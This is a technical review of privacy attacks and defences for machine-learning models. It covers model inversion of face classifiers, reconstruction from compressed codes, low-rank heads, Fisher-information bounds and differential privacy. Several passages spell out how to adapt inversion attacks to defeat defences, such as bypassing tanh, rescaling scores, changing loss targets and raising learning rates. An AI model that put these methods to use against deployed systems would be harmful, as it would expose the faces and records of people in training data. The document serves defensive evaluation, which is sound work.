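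The classifier also can't distinguish a bearded person without glasses from a beardless person with them, unless training changes the encoder to make the sum more useful. The need for accuracy therefore limits how small r can be. Two numbers are enough in principle to separate 530 people by arranging them around a circle, but neighbours would be only 0.7 degrees apart, so slight changes in a photograph would cause mistakes. With 30 numbers, people can be spaced much farther apart.

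Limiting the rank of a classification head has no effect if the limit is at or above the number of classes. A ten-class head has a rank of at most 10, so setting r = 30 removes no information. The method therefore suits models that recognise many people better than models that classify patients as "ill" or "healthy".

### Why a lower rank should leak less

*Rank Matters* introduces a measure of leakage, the ideal inversion error, and uses it to argue that higher-rank features are inherently more prone to leak. A simple argument also supports this. An attacker who has z can calculate Cz and decode that, so the best possible error from Cz is at least as large as the best possible error from z. By the same reasoning, adding rows to C can lower the best possible error but never raise it.

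In the linear case, which directions a head reads can matter more than how many it reads. In the earlier example of five uncorrelated features, the minimum error for a linear attacker was 20 when two numbers remained, and it falls to 10 with three. But a rank-3 head that reads the three features with the least variance leaves an error of 80, far more than a rank-2 head that reads the two with the most.

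The minimum also depends on the linear setting. A nonlinear encoder could in principle pack two numbers into one, for example by interleaving the digits of 0.37 and 0.52 to make 0.3572. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such an encoding, but we can't conclude from the number of dimensions alone that 30 precise numbers hold little information.

This argument concerns someone who observes Cz for a particular photograph. A model-inversion attacker sees only scores and gradients, not anyone's representation, so the argument supports the defence indirectly, and experiments are needed to measure how much worse the recovered faces become. *Rank Matters* reports that LoFt outperforms earlier defences against a wide range of attacks, including on high-resolution images and large models, where those defences often fail. Such comparisons usually rely on attack accuracy measured by a scoring classifier,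 and Ho and colleagues showed that this measure can reverse the order of two defences.

### Three changes with different effects

CALoR combined a low rank with tanh and lowered confidence, and only the low rank removes information.

The function tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, and its curve flattens on both sides of 0. Its slope is 1 at an input of 0, about 0.01 at 3 and about 0.0002 at 5. An attacker whose search enters these flat regions gets almost no gradient and stops making progress, which *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* counts as part of the protection. But tanh is invertible, so at full precision it loses no information about its input. An attacker with the weights could calculate gradients as if tanh were a straight line, or avoid tanh by searching for a particular value of Cz.

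Lowering confidence widens the gap between the scores of real photographs and the near-perfect score that the search aims for. An attacker who suspects that real photographs of the target score about 0.8 can replace the objective with

(s_c − 0.8)²

and stop at a typical score. The attacker would have to estimate the right value, perhaps by seeing how the model scores known members of other classes.

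So a defender who uses all three changes should measure the effect of each one separately. If removing the tanh restores the attack's accuracy, the earlier drop came from a harder search, and a better search may reverse it.

### What a narrow head leaves open

A low-rank head limits the information in the outputs that come after it. In the example, someone who sees only labels and scores gets at most 30 numbers' worth of information, even if the service returns all 530 scores. This limit should also hinder a decoder like the one Yang and colleagues trained on score lists, although 30 precise numbers may still describe a face quite well.

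The representation z before the head still has 2,048 numbers. The head's output doesn't depend on 2,018 directions in z, but the low-rank constraint doesn't make the encoder remove information from them. A split-inference server that receives z can train a decoder on all of it without using the head, and so can someone who steals face templates.

In split inference, the defender can close this gap by moving C to the user's device, which then sends only Cz, so the server never receives the directions of z that C discards. But the device must then run everything except the last small matrix, so the split spares it little computation. ResSFL avoids this extra work by placing a bottleneck at the layer where the network is already split.

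Conversely, a bottleneck at an early layer doesn't necessarily protect training data. An attacker with the weights can run a search through the whole network, including the narrow layer. If the 512 numbers hold enough information to recognise a person, that may also be enough to guide the search towards that person's face.

### What the defender has to train

The methods differ a good deal in how much of an existing system the defender must replace.

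| Method | Labels needed besides the task's | What the defender trains |
|---|---|---|
| Kung's projection | private attribute | projection by direct calculation, then the head |
| Minimax filter | private attribute | filter, task classifier and attacker, in alternation |
| ResSFL | none | encoder against a decoder, then the shared network |
| Osia's hybrid | none | encoder on pairs of inputs, then principal components |
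| MID and BiDO | none | whole network with a penalty |
| Sparse coding | none | network with new layers |
| LoFt | none | new head, and normally the encoder with it |

*Privacy Leakage on DNNs* identifies the need for fine-tuning or retraining as the main obstacle to defences that change how a model learns. Zhou and colleagues consider retraining impractical for large, well-established models, so they altered the returned scores instead.

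As a compromise that requires no training, the defender can replace the existing matrix W with a low-rank version by calculating its singular value decomposition and keeping the r largest terms. This gives the rank-r matrix closest to W, measured by the squared difference between weights. Because the encoder isn't adapted to the new head, accuracy may fall further than with a head trained at that rank. Anyone who has already downloaded the original weights can also still attack them after the head is replaced.

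## What noise adds and what can be guaranteed

Shortening a representation may or may not guarantee that nobody can recover the input, depending on what counts as recovery. Suppose an encoder sends 783 of the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit and drops one in the corner. No function can invert this encoder, because the missing pixel could have any brightness and so infinitely many images share each code. But an attacker who assumes the missing pixel is black will almost always recover the exact image.

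### What a proof of non-invertibility covers

*Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (Samuelson, 2026) presents VEIL, a system from Integrated Quantum Technologies, where Samuelson is an executive. VEIL trains an encoder for one prediction task, keeps it beside the private database and lets only the codes leave. For handwritten digits, each code is two numbers, from which a simple classifier identifies the digit correctly 98.6 per cent of the time. Samuelson makes about the strongest claim for short codes, arguing that inverting VEIL's is logically impossible, even for someone with the encoder's weights and unlimited computing power.

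The proof uses a theorem from topology. A continuous function that maps an open region of D-dimensional space into fewer than D dimensions must send some different points to the same place. Neural networks are continuous, so a compressing encoder has no exact inverse on such a region. The proof is correct, but it applies equally to the encoder that drops one corner pixel.

In an open region, an input can move slightly in any of the D directions and still be a possible input. Samuelson states this assumption as a requirement that the data not lie on a low-dimensional surface that the attacker knows. Photographs may not meet this requirement, since attacks with generative models rely on plausible photographs filling only a small part of the space of possible images.

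The theorem doesn't support Samuelson's next claim, that even an ideal attacker must sometimes guess wrongly. Samuelson applies it to the finite-precision numbers that computers use, but the theorem needs an open region of inputs, and a finite set contains none. A pair of 32-bit numbers can take 2⁶⁴ values, more than enough to give each of the dataset's 70,000 digit images its own code. Some of the 2⁶²⁷² possible pixel patterns must share a code, but nearly all possible patterns look like static.

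Samuelson puts the chance of a correct reconstruction at about 1 in 2³²ᴰ. This assumes that the attacker has no prior knowledge, so every pattern of bits is equally likely. It also counts a reconstruction as a failure if a single pixel is off by one shade of grey.

For an attacker who has only the codes, the paper goes further and claims infinite uncertainty, because the input might have any number of dimensions. It says the uncertainty diverges even if the probability of longer inputs falls exponentially, but with 32 bits per dimension it stays finite. If the probability of d dimensions is 1/2ᵈ, the average uncertainty about the values is at most the sum of 32d/2ᵈ, which is 64 bits. Someone who breaks into a hospital's server also has a fair idea of what kind of data it encodes, which narrows the likely number of dimensions.

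### VEIL's decoder tests

Samuelson also trained decoders on matched pairs of codes and inputs, which gives the attacker more information than VEIL's design should allow. On eight datasets, including digits, house prices, loan applications and mammograms, no decoder did significantly better than guessing the average for each numerical field and the most common value for each categorical field.

This is probably weak evidence, because the digit result suggests the decoders were poor. An attacker could identify the digit from the code 98.6 per cent of the time and return the average image of that digit, which is closer to the original than the average of all digits. The trained decoder did slightly worse than returning the overall average image, so it missed information that was in the code. On pictures of clothing and on mammograms, the decoder scored far below the baseline, by 45 and 97 in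 the paper's units, which suggests it was broken.

Attribute inference succeeded on two of the eight datasets. From the digit codes, an attacker could tell odd from even 35 percentage points more often than the baseline, which is an accuracy of about 86 per cent if the baseline is guessing the more common answer. This underestimates the leak, since anyone who identifies the digit also knows whether it is odd. From the clothing codes, the attacker could tell whether a garment was for the upper body about 40 percentage points more often than the baseline.

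Samuelson accepts that codes can reveal attributes correlated with the task, and recommends preventing outsiders from linking codes to people or submitting their own inputs. These controls may protect VEIL's users more than the proof does. They are harder to apply in split inference, where the encoder runs on users' own devices.

### An attack on two numbers per record

Researchers often publish a dataset as a scatter plot, with each record reduced to two coordinates. Lumbut and Ponnoprat (2024), in *Investigating Privacy Leakage in Dimensionality Reduction Methods via Reconstruction Attack*, try to reconstruct one record from such a plot. Their attacker knows every other record, the reduction method and a collection of similar public data. They concede that such an attacker is unrealistic, but a defence that withstands this attacker should also withstand weaker attackers.

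The attacker adds a public image to the known records, runs the reduction method on the whole set and saves the coordinates of every record. Repeating this with 4,000 public images gives 4,000 examples of how the plot depends on the missing record. The attacker trains a network on these examples to predict the added image from the plot, then applies it to the published plot.

The table gives the mean squared error on handwritten digits when the attacker knew 199 other records. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the variance of these images is about 0.067, which gives the approximate normalised errors in the last column.

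| Reduction method | Mean squared error | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 0.037 | 0.55 |
| Isomap | 0.055 | 0.82 |
| Multidimensional scaling | 0.074 | 1.10 |
| t-SNE | 0.074 | 1.10 |
| UMAP | 0.079 | 1.18 |
| Sparse random projection | 0.082 | 1.22 |

The attacker does surprisingly well against principal components. Two components carry only about 17 per cent of the variance of such digits, so a linear decoder given only the target's own coordinates would have a normalised error of about 0.83. The network can use nonlinear patterns, and it also receives everyone else's coordinates, which shift slightly with the missing record because the method computes its axes from the whole dataset. With 999 known records, the plot contains 2,000 numbers, more than the 784 pixels the attacker wants to recover, so counting dimensions per record understates the information available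 to the attacker.

On chest X-rays, principal components were again the most vulnerable method, but all the reconstructions were poor.

Lumbut and Ponnoprat conclude that methods with a random element resist the attack, and recommend them where privacy matters. The evidence for this is thin, because all four such methods in the table have normalised errors above 1, which suggests a poor decoder. Random projection may instead have resisted the attack because its outputs use so few pixels. As they describe their sparse version, each of the two outputs depends on one pixel on average, so the plot would contain very little information about the target, however the attacker decoded it.

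Their test of noise has a similar weakness. They added noise to the images before reducing them, but decoded the results with networks trained on clean images. They also measured how much the noise changed the reconstruction, instead of how far the reconstruction was from the original image. A large change shows that noise disrupts a decoder that was not trained on noisy images.

### Noise as a soft form of truncation

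Suppose a component has variance v and the device adds independent noise of variance s before sending it. The attacker's best linear estimate multiplies the received value by v/(v + s), which is also the share of the component's variance that the estimate explains. The remaining mean squared error is vs/(v + s).

Take three uncorrelated components with variances 9, 1 and 0.01, and add the same amount of noise to each:

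| Variance of component | Explained, noise variance 1 | Explained, noise variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 50% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 50% |

Noise of variance 1 practically removes the smallest component, halves what the attacker learns about the middle one and barely affects the largest. Truncation to one component would let the attacker learn all of the largest component and nothing about the other two. Adding the same amount of noise to every component therefore has much the same effect as dropping the low-variance ones, except that the cut-off is gradual.

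An attacker can undo the third component's small size by multiplying it by 10, but if noise of variance 1 has been added, this also raises the noise variance to 100.

This is why shrinking a private direction and adding noise work well together. In the earlier fine-tuning example, training reduced the variance due to identity from 9 to 0.09 and left the variance due to gender at 1. With noise of variance 1, an attacker could have explained 90 per cent of the identity component before fine-tuning, but can explain only 8 per cent afterwards. The server can still explain half of the gender component. If the task depended on a low-variance component, noise would damage the task first.

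If a device sends the same photograph 100 times with fresh noise each time, the attacker can average the copies. This reduces the noise variance from 1 to 0.01 and makes the middle component almost fully readable, as the last column of the table shows. A device can avoid this by generating the noise once for each photograph and reusing it.

### A lower limit on reconstruction error

The formula v/(v + s) applies to linear estimates, but a guarantee has to cover every decoder, including ones nobody has built yet. Maeng, Guo and colleagues derive such a guarantee for encoders that add noise in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information* (2023). They build on Fisher information leakage, a measure that Hannun and colleagues used in 2021 and Guo and colleagues summarised in a single number in 2022.

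Fisher information measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input, compared with the noise. Let J(x) be the matrix that records how each output number responds to each of the d input values, and let the noise have variance σ². The Fisher information matrix is

I(x) = J(x)ᵀJ(x) / σ²

and the leakage, dFIL, is the sum of its diagonal entries divided by d. For an unbiased attacker, one whose guesses average out to the true input whatever that input is, the mean squared error can't be lower than

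1 / dFIL

For example, suppose the input is one number x and the device sends 2x plus noise of variance 1. The output moves by 2 for each unit of x, so the Fisher information is 4 and the limit is 0.25. An attacker who halves the received number has exactly this error.

Real attackers are rarely unbiased, because they use priors. If x has variance 0.04, an attacker who ignores the device and always guesses the average has an error of 0.04, far below the supposed limit of 0.25. Maeng and colleagues therefore use a Bayesian version, based on a classical result called the van Trees inequality:

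mean squared error ≥ 1 / (average dFIL + prior information)

The prior information measures how tightly the data distribution constrains the input before the attacker sees anything. For a normal distribution, it is 1 divided by the variance, or 25 in the example. The limit becomes 1/(4 + 25), or 0.034, which is also the error of the best linear estimate. This limit applies to any attacker.

Maeng and colleagues tested both limits on artificial data. They used a random matrix to expand 784 normally distributed values to 10,000 dimensions, then added noise. This setup is close to the linear encoder of hyperdimensional computing. The error of a least-squares attack, which is unbiased, matched the first limit. An attack that also used the known distribution of the data could get an error below the first limit, but not below the Bayesian limit.

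The limit is an average over inputs, so some people's photographs may be much easier to reconstruct than it suggests, whereas the EDPB's test for anonymity covers any data subject. The limit applies to squared error, which Maeng and colleagues say need not stop other attacks, such as inferring a property. For the limit to hold, the network must also be smooth, which may mean replacing some of its layers.

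The theorem is exact, but the limit it gives for real images depends on the prior, which is the largest source of uncertainty. Nobody knows the exact distribution of photographs, so the defender has to estimate the prior information from examples. If the estimate misses regularities that an attacker can exploit, the calculated limit is too high and an attack can beat it.

### A limit for narrow codes without noise

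The Bayesian limit does not help a defender who reduces dimensions without adding noise. As σ² approaches zero, dFIL grows without bound and the limit falls to zero, even if the encoder discards nearly all of its input.

This happens because dFIL adds up all the directions before the formula inverts the sum, so one clear direction can make the limit small even when others are missing. Suppose an input has two independent, normally distributed values, each with variance 1. The device sends the first with noise of variance 0.0001 and never sends the second. The average error per value is about 0.5, since the attacker knows the first value almost exactly and has to guess the second. But the Fisher information is 10,000 for the first value and 0 for the second, so the limit is 2/(10,000 + 2), or about 0.0002.

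Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, keep the directions separate. Their limit is

mean squared error ≥ (1/d) · trace[(I + S)⁻¹]

where I is now the average Fisher information matrix, S is the matrix of prior information, and the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. In the example this gives ½ · (1/10,001 + 1/1), or 0.50, which is the right answer.

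They also derive a limit for encoders with no noise at all:

mean squared error ≥ (1/d) · trace[(UᵀSU)⁻¹]

The columns of U are the input directions that the encoder ignores. The limit is high when the encoder ignores many directions that the attacker can't guess from the prior.

The formula also accounts for what the attacker can infer from the values that remain. Suppose the inputs are normally distributed and form the elongated cloud described at the start, with variances of 5 and a covariance of 4. If the encoder drops the second coordinate, the formula gives a total squared error of 1.8, or 0.9 per coordinate. The total matches the error found earlier when an attacker estimated a masked coordinate from the other one. If the encoder instead drops the thin direction across the cloud, the total is 1.

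The limit given by the same formula depends heavily on Samuelson's assumption about the data. If the second coordinate always lay within about 0.01 of the first, an encoder that dropped it would still be impossible to invert exactly. But the prior information about the missing direction would be about 10,000, so the lower limit on total squared error would be only 0.0001.

A more serious restriction is that U contains only directions the encoder ignores for every input. A neural network with a bottleneck ignores some directions at each photograph, but these can differ between photographs. For example, an encoder that outputs the larger of two neighbouring pixel values ignores whichever pixel is darker. Neither pixel is ignored for every input, so U is empty and the limit is zero, even though no attacker could reliably recover both pixels.

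Reducing dimensions can therefore provide a guarantee of this kind when the reduction is a fixed linear projection of the input. Compressing photographs to two or four principal components before they enter a network, as Gawron and Stubbings did, would qualify. For a mask on a deep network's representation, or a trained bottleneck, the guaranteed limit may be zero even if inversion is hard in practice.

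Hwang and colleagues name split inference as one use of their limits. Their attacker knows the encoder and the input distribution, which makes it a good match for a curious server. They report that the limits held for the encoders and attacks they tested on handwritten digits and small colour pictures. Natural images don't satisfy the mathematical conditions for the limits, so Hwang's team first added a little noise to each image, as Maeng and colleagues had done, and used a diffusion model to improve the estimate of the prior.

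They also extend the method from squared error to distances between features, including the perceptual distance LPIPS. If the encoder discards the directions that affect the chosen distance, the limit stays high even without noise. If it keeps them, only noise can prevent an accurate reconstruction.

### Differential privacy and the length of a hypervector

Differential privacy gives a different kind of guarantee. It limits how much the published result of a computation can depend on any one record. Let A and B be two training sets that differ in one record. A randomised training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set R of possible models,

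P(model trained on A is in R) ≤ e^ε · P(model trained on B is in R) + δ

A small ε means that someone who sees the model can hardly tell whether a particular record was in the training data. With ε = 1, including the record can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ.

The usual method is to add normally distributed noise to the result. The noise must be proportional to the sensitivity, the largest change that one record can make to the result. Khaleghi and colleagues, in Prive-HD, set the standard deviation of the noise to the sensitivity times a factor that depends on ε and δ. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the factor is about 4.75.

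In simple hyperdimensional training, adding a record adds one hypervector to one class vector, so the sensitivity is the length of that hypervector. Each of its D entries is a sum of d terms worth +1 or −1 and has a variance of about d, which gives

sensitivity ≈ √(D · d)

For spoken letters, with 617 features and 10,000 entries, this is 2,484, and the noise on every entry would have a standard deviation of about 11,800. A typical entry of one hypervector is about 25, so even 240 recordings that agreed perfectly would add up to only about 6,000 in that entry.

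The sensitivity grows with the square root of the number of entries, D, so pruning entries reduces the noise required. Rounding the entries also lowers the sensitivity. If half of them become 0 and the rest +1 or −1, the vector's typical length is √(D/2). Khaleghi and colleagues used both methods to reduce the sensitivity from 2,484 to 22.3, which fits their formula for 1,000 rounded entries. Pruning accounts for a factor of 3.2 in this 111-fold reduction, and rounding for a factor of about 35.

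That overstates the gain. Rounding also shrinks a typical entry by a factor of 35, from about 25 to 0.7, so the signal falls as much as the noise. Dividing every entry by 35 would have reduced the sensitivity equally without improving the signal relative to the noise. Rounding helps because it sets a firm maximum. Differential privacy needs the largest possible change, and 2,484 is only a typical length. So is 22.3; the maximum is 31.6, reached when none of the 1,000 rounded entries is zero.

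Pruning helps only if the defender chooses the entries well. The classifier adds up evidence from all the entries, which partly averages out the noise. Pruning at random reduces the noise in each remaining entry but also reduces the averaging. These effects cancel, so random pruning does not improve the ratio of signal to noise. In the speech example from Prive-HD, however, the 6,000 entries closest to zero supplied only 20 per cent of the score. Keeping only the other 4,000 retains 80 per cent of the score and cuts the total noise to 40 per cent of its original level, which doubles the ratio.

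On a face dataset, accuracy at ε = 1 was within 1.4 per cent of the model without privacy, and the best number of entries was 7,000. On handwritten digits, Khaleghi and colleagues reached ε = 2 with 5,000 rounded entries and lost about 1 per cent of accuracy. They compare this with about 4 per cent for an earlier neural network at the same ε. More training data also helped, because the class vectors grow with the number of records while the noise stays the same.

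Their calculation doesn't account for how they choose which entries to prune. They look at class vectors built from the private records, so the choice depends on those records and the noise doesn't cover it. Retraining causes the other problem described earlier, since one record can then change many additions and subtractions. A defender could avoid the first problem by using public data to choose which entries to prune.

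### Whose records the guarantee covers

The guarantee in Prive-HD covers the training records but not the queries, the new inputs that users send for classification. Khaleghi and colleagues protect queries only by rounding and masking them, with no noise and no ε. Jalil Piran and colleagues also present the two protections separately in DP-HD, adding noise to the model and removing low-variance dimensions from the queries, so the published ε doesn't cover a user's query in either system.

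Even for training data, the differential privacy guarantee covers one record at a time. If a class consists of seven photographs of one person, a model with ε = 1 for each photograph has an ε of roughly 7 for the person, which allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of up to about 1,100 (e⁷). This weaker guarantee matters for model inversion because the attack recovers what a person's photographs have in common. Differential privacy also does not hide patterns in the population, such as the link between warfarin dose and genotype.

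A defender could instead apply differential privacy to each query, but any two photographs would then have to produce nearly the same distribution of codes. Hwang and colleagues cite a proof by Carlini and colleagues that an encoding can't be both strongly indistinguishable in this sense and useful. For example, suppose a face recogniser on the server names the right person among 530 with 99 per cent accuracy, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the other names. It is then about 52,000 times as likely to give a person's name for a photograph of that person as for a photograph of someone else. Even with δ = 0, ε would have to be at least 10.9, which is a very weak guarantee.

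## Retesting a defence against an attacker who knows it

Few of the defences described so far have a guarantee that covers real photographs, so most claims about them rest on failed attacks. An attack may fail because the defence removed the information, or because nobody adapted the attack to the defence. To find out which, a defender has to run adaptive attacks, which take full account of how the defence works.

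### A procedure for the evaluator

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* distinguishes between attackers who don't know that a defence exists, those who know how it works but not its parameters, and those who know both. An evaluator should normally start with the best-informed attacker, because a mask shows up as zeros in every representation and a user may be able to read a projection from the device's software. The test then has five steps.

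1. Give the attacker the mask, the projection or the narrow layer.
2. Train a new decoder on defended representations, with as much data and training time as the decoder for the undefended system had.
3. If the attack is a search, try several losses and step sizes and report the most successful combination.
4. Score the reconstructions with more than one classifier, including one trained in a different way.
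5. Score the null baseline too, such as the average image or a random face from the generator.

The evaluator should also run the attack against an undefended copy of the model to check that it works, and compare a white-box attack, which uses the model's weights, with a query-only attack. A white-box attacker can do everything a query-only attacker can, so if the query-only attack does better, the white-box attack is broken and its failure is not evidence of privacy.

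An attack's success can depend on its loss function. One detector in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* flags an image as altered if the network's answer changes when random units are switched off. The first attack tailored to this detector combined two goals in one loss, and the detector still caught 60 per cent of the altered images. The loss varied over several orders of magnitude, so no fixed weighting could balance it against the size of the alteration. With better losses, the paper's attacks defeated all ten detectors it examined.

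### Defences that make the search harder

Several defences against model inversion seem to work mainly by obstructing the attacker's search. Ordinary training sets a target probability of 1 for the right person and 0 for everyone else. Negative label smoothing (NegLS) sets the targets for C people to

1 − α + α/C for the right person, and α/C for each of the others

with a negative α. For 530 people and α = −0.05, the right person's target is about 1.05 and the others' are slightly below 0. No probability can reach 1.05, so training keeps pushing the classifier towards overconfidence.

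Three more defences are RoLSS, RoLSS-SSF and TL-DMI, whose ranking changed when Ho and colleagues replaced the scoring classifier with a judge. Skip connections give gradients a shorter path back to the image, so RoLSS removes the one in the last stage of the network, and RoLSS-SSF only weakens it. TL-DMI trains only the later layers on private photographs, and its developers argue that fewer layers then hold private information.

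*Confidently Wrong* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) explains how overconfidence misleads the attacker's search. The researchers tested a ResNet-152 on faces of people it had not been trained to recognise and recorded the probability it assigned to its top match. The average was 0.42 without a defence and 0.90 with NegLS. With NegLS, an attacker who starts from a random face therefore soon reaches a near-perfect score while the face still looks nothing like the target.

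They then divided an overconfident classifier's raw scores by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. This leaves every label unchanged, but increasing T from 4 to 35 raised attack accuracy from 29 to 84 per cent. An attacker with the weights can do the same. The standard attack's main loss already rescales the raw scores, so the improvement probably came from the stages where the attacker picks the most promising faces, a choice that is almost random if nearly every face scores close to 1.

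Overconfidence also harms the operator, because it makes the classifier worse at rejecting strangers. At a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of photographs of known people, the NegLS classifier also accepted 97.6 per cent of photographs of strangers, compared with 19.4 per cent for the undefended classifier.

### Thirteen ways of training, attacked again

Smith and colleagues retested these defences and others by comparing 13 ways of training a face classifier, using two datasets (FaceScrub and CelebA) and two network designs (ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169). They ran the standard Plug & Play attack on each classifier, targeting 100 people, then ran two adapted versions with the same generator.

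The adapted versions use the larger steps and the logarithmic losses mentioned earlier. They raise the learning rate tenfold, from 0.005 to 0.05, and minimise

L = −Σ qⱼ log pⱼ

where pⱼ is the probability that the classifier gives to person j and qⱼ is the attacker's target for it. One version uses the ordinary targets of 1 and 0. The other borrows the NegLS targets with α = −0.05. At a probability of 0.99, the gradient with respect to the target person's raw score is then about −0.06 instead of −0.01, so the search keeps moving.

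The table gives attack accuracy on ResNet-152 in per cent. "Strongest" is the best of the three attacks for that classifier.

| Training | What it changes | FaceScrub, standard | FaceScrub, strongest | CelebA, standard | CelebA, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | | 82.3 | 96.9 | 45.9 | 69.5 |
| MID | limits information in a late layer | 39.1 | 59.0 | 47.4 | 78.1 |
| BiDO | penalises dependence on the input | 75.4 | 87.6 | 36.2 | 52.1 |
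| TL-DMI | trains only later layers on private data | 15.1 | 45.9 | 28.1 | 51.3 |
| NegLS | sets overconfident targets | 10.5 | 69.2 | 34.0 | 35.9 |
| RoLSS | removes a skip connection | 47.4 | 63.1 | 4.6 | 7.2 |
| RoLSS-SSF | weakens a skip connection | 34.3 | 49.2 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| MIDRE | erases patches of training photographs | 45.6 | 70.4 | 16.7 | 25.8 |
| Trap-MID | plants trigger patterns to lure the search | 40.1 | 87.3 | 9.2 | 30.2 |
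| Mixup | blends pairs of photographs and labels | 48.8 | 90.6 | 25.6 | 66.8 |
| Adversarial training, weaker | trains on slightly altered images | 67.6 | 84.2 | 41.5 | 56.9 |
| Adversarial training, stronger | trains on more heavily altered images | 43.0 | 63.2 | 26.6 | 36.4 |
| AT-AT | trains towards faint patterns | 5.8 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 5.5 |

Attack accuracy rose in 25 of the 26 cases. It also rose against the undefended classifier, reaching 96.9 per cent on FaceScrub, so the defences on that dataset should be compared with that figure. They still help, but much less than before. NegLS cut attack accuracy by 72 points under the standard attack but by only 28 under the strongest. The reduction from TL-DMI fell from 67 points to 51, which is now larger than that from NegLS.

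RoLSS looks excellent on CelebA mainly because the defended classifier is inaccurate. It correctly identified the person in only 53.7 per cent of test photographs, compared with 84.5 per cent for the undefended network.

Neither adapted attack is better in every case. Against BiDO on FaceScrub, the NegLS targets raised attack accuracy from 75.4 to 87.6 per cent, while ordinary targets at the same learning rate lowered it to 57.5 per cent. Smith and colleagues made the same changes to IF-GMI, the attack that searches the generator block by block. The changes did not improve it against ten of the 13 FaceScrub classifiers, but they raised its accuracy against NegLS from 8.7 to 53.2 per cent. An evaluator therefore has to try several versions of an attack against each defence.

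The original tests of NegLS included a higher learning rate and the logarithmic loss, but according to Smith and colleagues they never combined the two and so missed the leak. The gap varies by dataset and network. Attack accuracy against NegLS hardly changed on CelebA with a ResNet-152, but rose from 20.8 to 83.9 per cent on FaceScrub with a DenseNet-169.

Mixup shows why this retesting matters for new defences. Zhang and colleagues recommend it as a defence that avoids overconfidence, and report an attack accuracy of 10.9 per cent on FaceScrub, using only attacks with the default Poincaré loss. Smith and colleagues' attack on a Mixup classifier reached 90.6 per cent, but that classifier was trained mostly on blends dominated by one photograph, while Zhang and colleagues used more even blends. The more even blending may survive an adapted attack, but the 10.9 per cent result does not establish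 whether it would.

### The same images, scored twice

Smith and colleagues scored each set of reconstructions with two versions of the same network, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, which makes a network rely more on visible features and less on faint patterns. The two versions were about equally reliable on real FaceScrub photographs, at 96.9 and 93.3 per cent.

The two scorers gave very different results on reconstructions. Against the classifier with stronger adversarial training, the standard attack's accuracy was 43.0 per cent with the ordinary scorer and 90.1 per cent with the adversarially trained one. Against the undefended classifier, the figures were 82.3 and 46.3 per cent respectively.

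Smith and colleagues treat neither scorer as correct. They conclude that the usual measure understates leakage from classifiers that rely on visible features. This may be right, but the results also fit a simpler explanation, that each scorer favours images from a classifier trained like itself. Distances measured with a separate face-recognition network give little support to the higher figure. The average distance to the nearest real photograph was 0.85 for the classifier with stronger adversarial training and 0.81 for the undefended one, so the former's reconstructions were, if anything, slightly less faithful. When two scorers disagree this much, the evaluator should show the images to people or to a general-purpose judge like the one Ho and colleagues used.

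### The missing test of low-rank heads

None of the 13 conditions used a low-rank head. This is an important gap, because Yu and colleagues placed the tanh function in theirs specifically to weaken the attacker's gradients. They attacked several versions of a high-resolution ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub, using IF-GMI:

| Classification head | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.5% | 99.2% |
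| Low rank, without tanh | 96.7% | 82.0% |
| Low rank, with tanh | 96.6% | 64.8% |
| Low rank, with tanh and lowered confidence | 96.8% | 60.8% |

The low rank and the tanh each account for about 17 points of the reduction. Only the low rank removes information, so a better search could remove half of the protection in the third row.

The evidence that lowering the rank itself protects against the attack is stronger at low resolution. With tanh used at every rank, attack accuracy fell from 77.8 per cent at rank 512 to 48.2 at rank 100 and 13.0 at rank 30, while test accuracy fell only from 98.6 to 97.1 per cent. Attack accuracy was also only 12.6 per cent against a different low-resolution head that did not use tanh.

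Small gradients alone don't necessarily stop a search. The Plug & Play attack uses the Adam optimiser, which divides each gradient by its recent size, so gradients that shrink evenly produce almost the same steps. Tanh probably interferes by flattening some directions much more than others. To test this, an evaluator could repeat the attack with the NegLS targets and several learning rates, and bypass the tanh in the ways suggested earlier. Zhang and colleagues measured 25.1 per cent for LoFt on FaceScrub, but again only with the default loss. On CelebA they measured 20.4 per cent, but LoFt lowered test accuracy by 16 points.

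### Dependence, memorisation and missing pixels

If defences like BiDO protect training data by making a network depend less on its input, successfully defended networks should show less dependence. Torp and colleagues checked this with HSIC, the measure of dependence that BiDO penalises. They calculated it between FaceScrub photographs and the output of each of a ResNet-152's four blocks.

| Training | Attack accuracy | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
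|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 88.2% | 71.7 | 72.3 | 72.7 | 72.7 |
| TL-DMI | 19.0% | 71.7 | 72.5 | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| NegLS | 16.0% | 71.6 | 72.3 | 72.3 | 73.6 |
| BiDO, usual settings | 78.0% | 73.7 | 73.7 | 73.7 | 73.6 |
| BiDO, retuned to lower HSIC | 81.5% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 9.3 | 71.8 |

TL-DMI and NegLS greatly reduced attack accuracy without changing the measured dependence. Retuning BiDO cut dependence sharply in three blocks, but the network leaked slightly more than with the usual settings.

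This is good evidence that lowering HSIC in the early blocks doesn't protect training data, but weaker evidence about dependence in general. HSIC in the last block, which feeds the classification head, stayed near 72 even after retuning. Most of the other values are also close to 72, so the measure may be near its ceiling and barely register differences.

Torp and colleagues' experiments with shuffled names and deleted pixels, described earlier, support the same conclusion. Reconstructions from the network that memorised its photographs were at an average distance of 1.25 from the real faces, compared with 0.77 for an ordinary network. Attack accuracy was 59 per cent on the network trained without 97 per cent of the pixels, compared with 16 per cent on a TL-DMI network with the same test accuracy.

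The missing-pixel result also shows that a lower bound on the error of unbiased attackers guarantees little privacy. Under such a bound, the deleted pixels would count as perfectly safe, but the generator's biased guesses at them can still resemble the person.

### Privacy against robustness

Torp and colleagues propose that these defences work by making a classifier rely less on visible features and more on the faint patterns described earlier. If so, more private classifiers would be less robust to adversarial examples.

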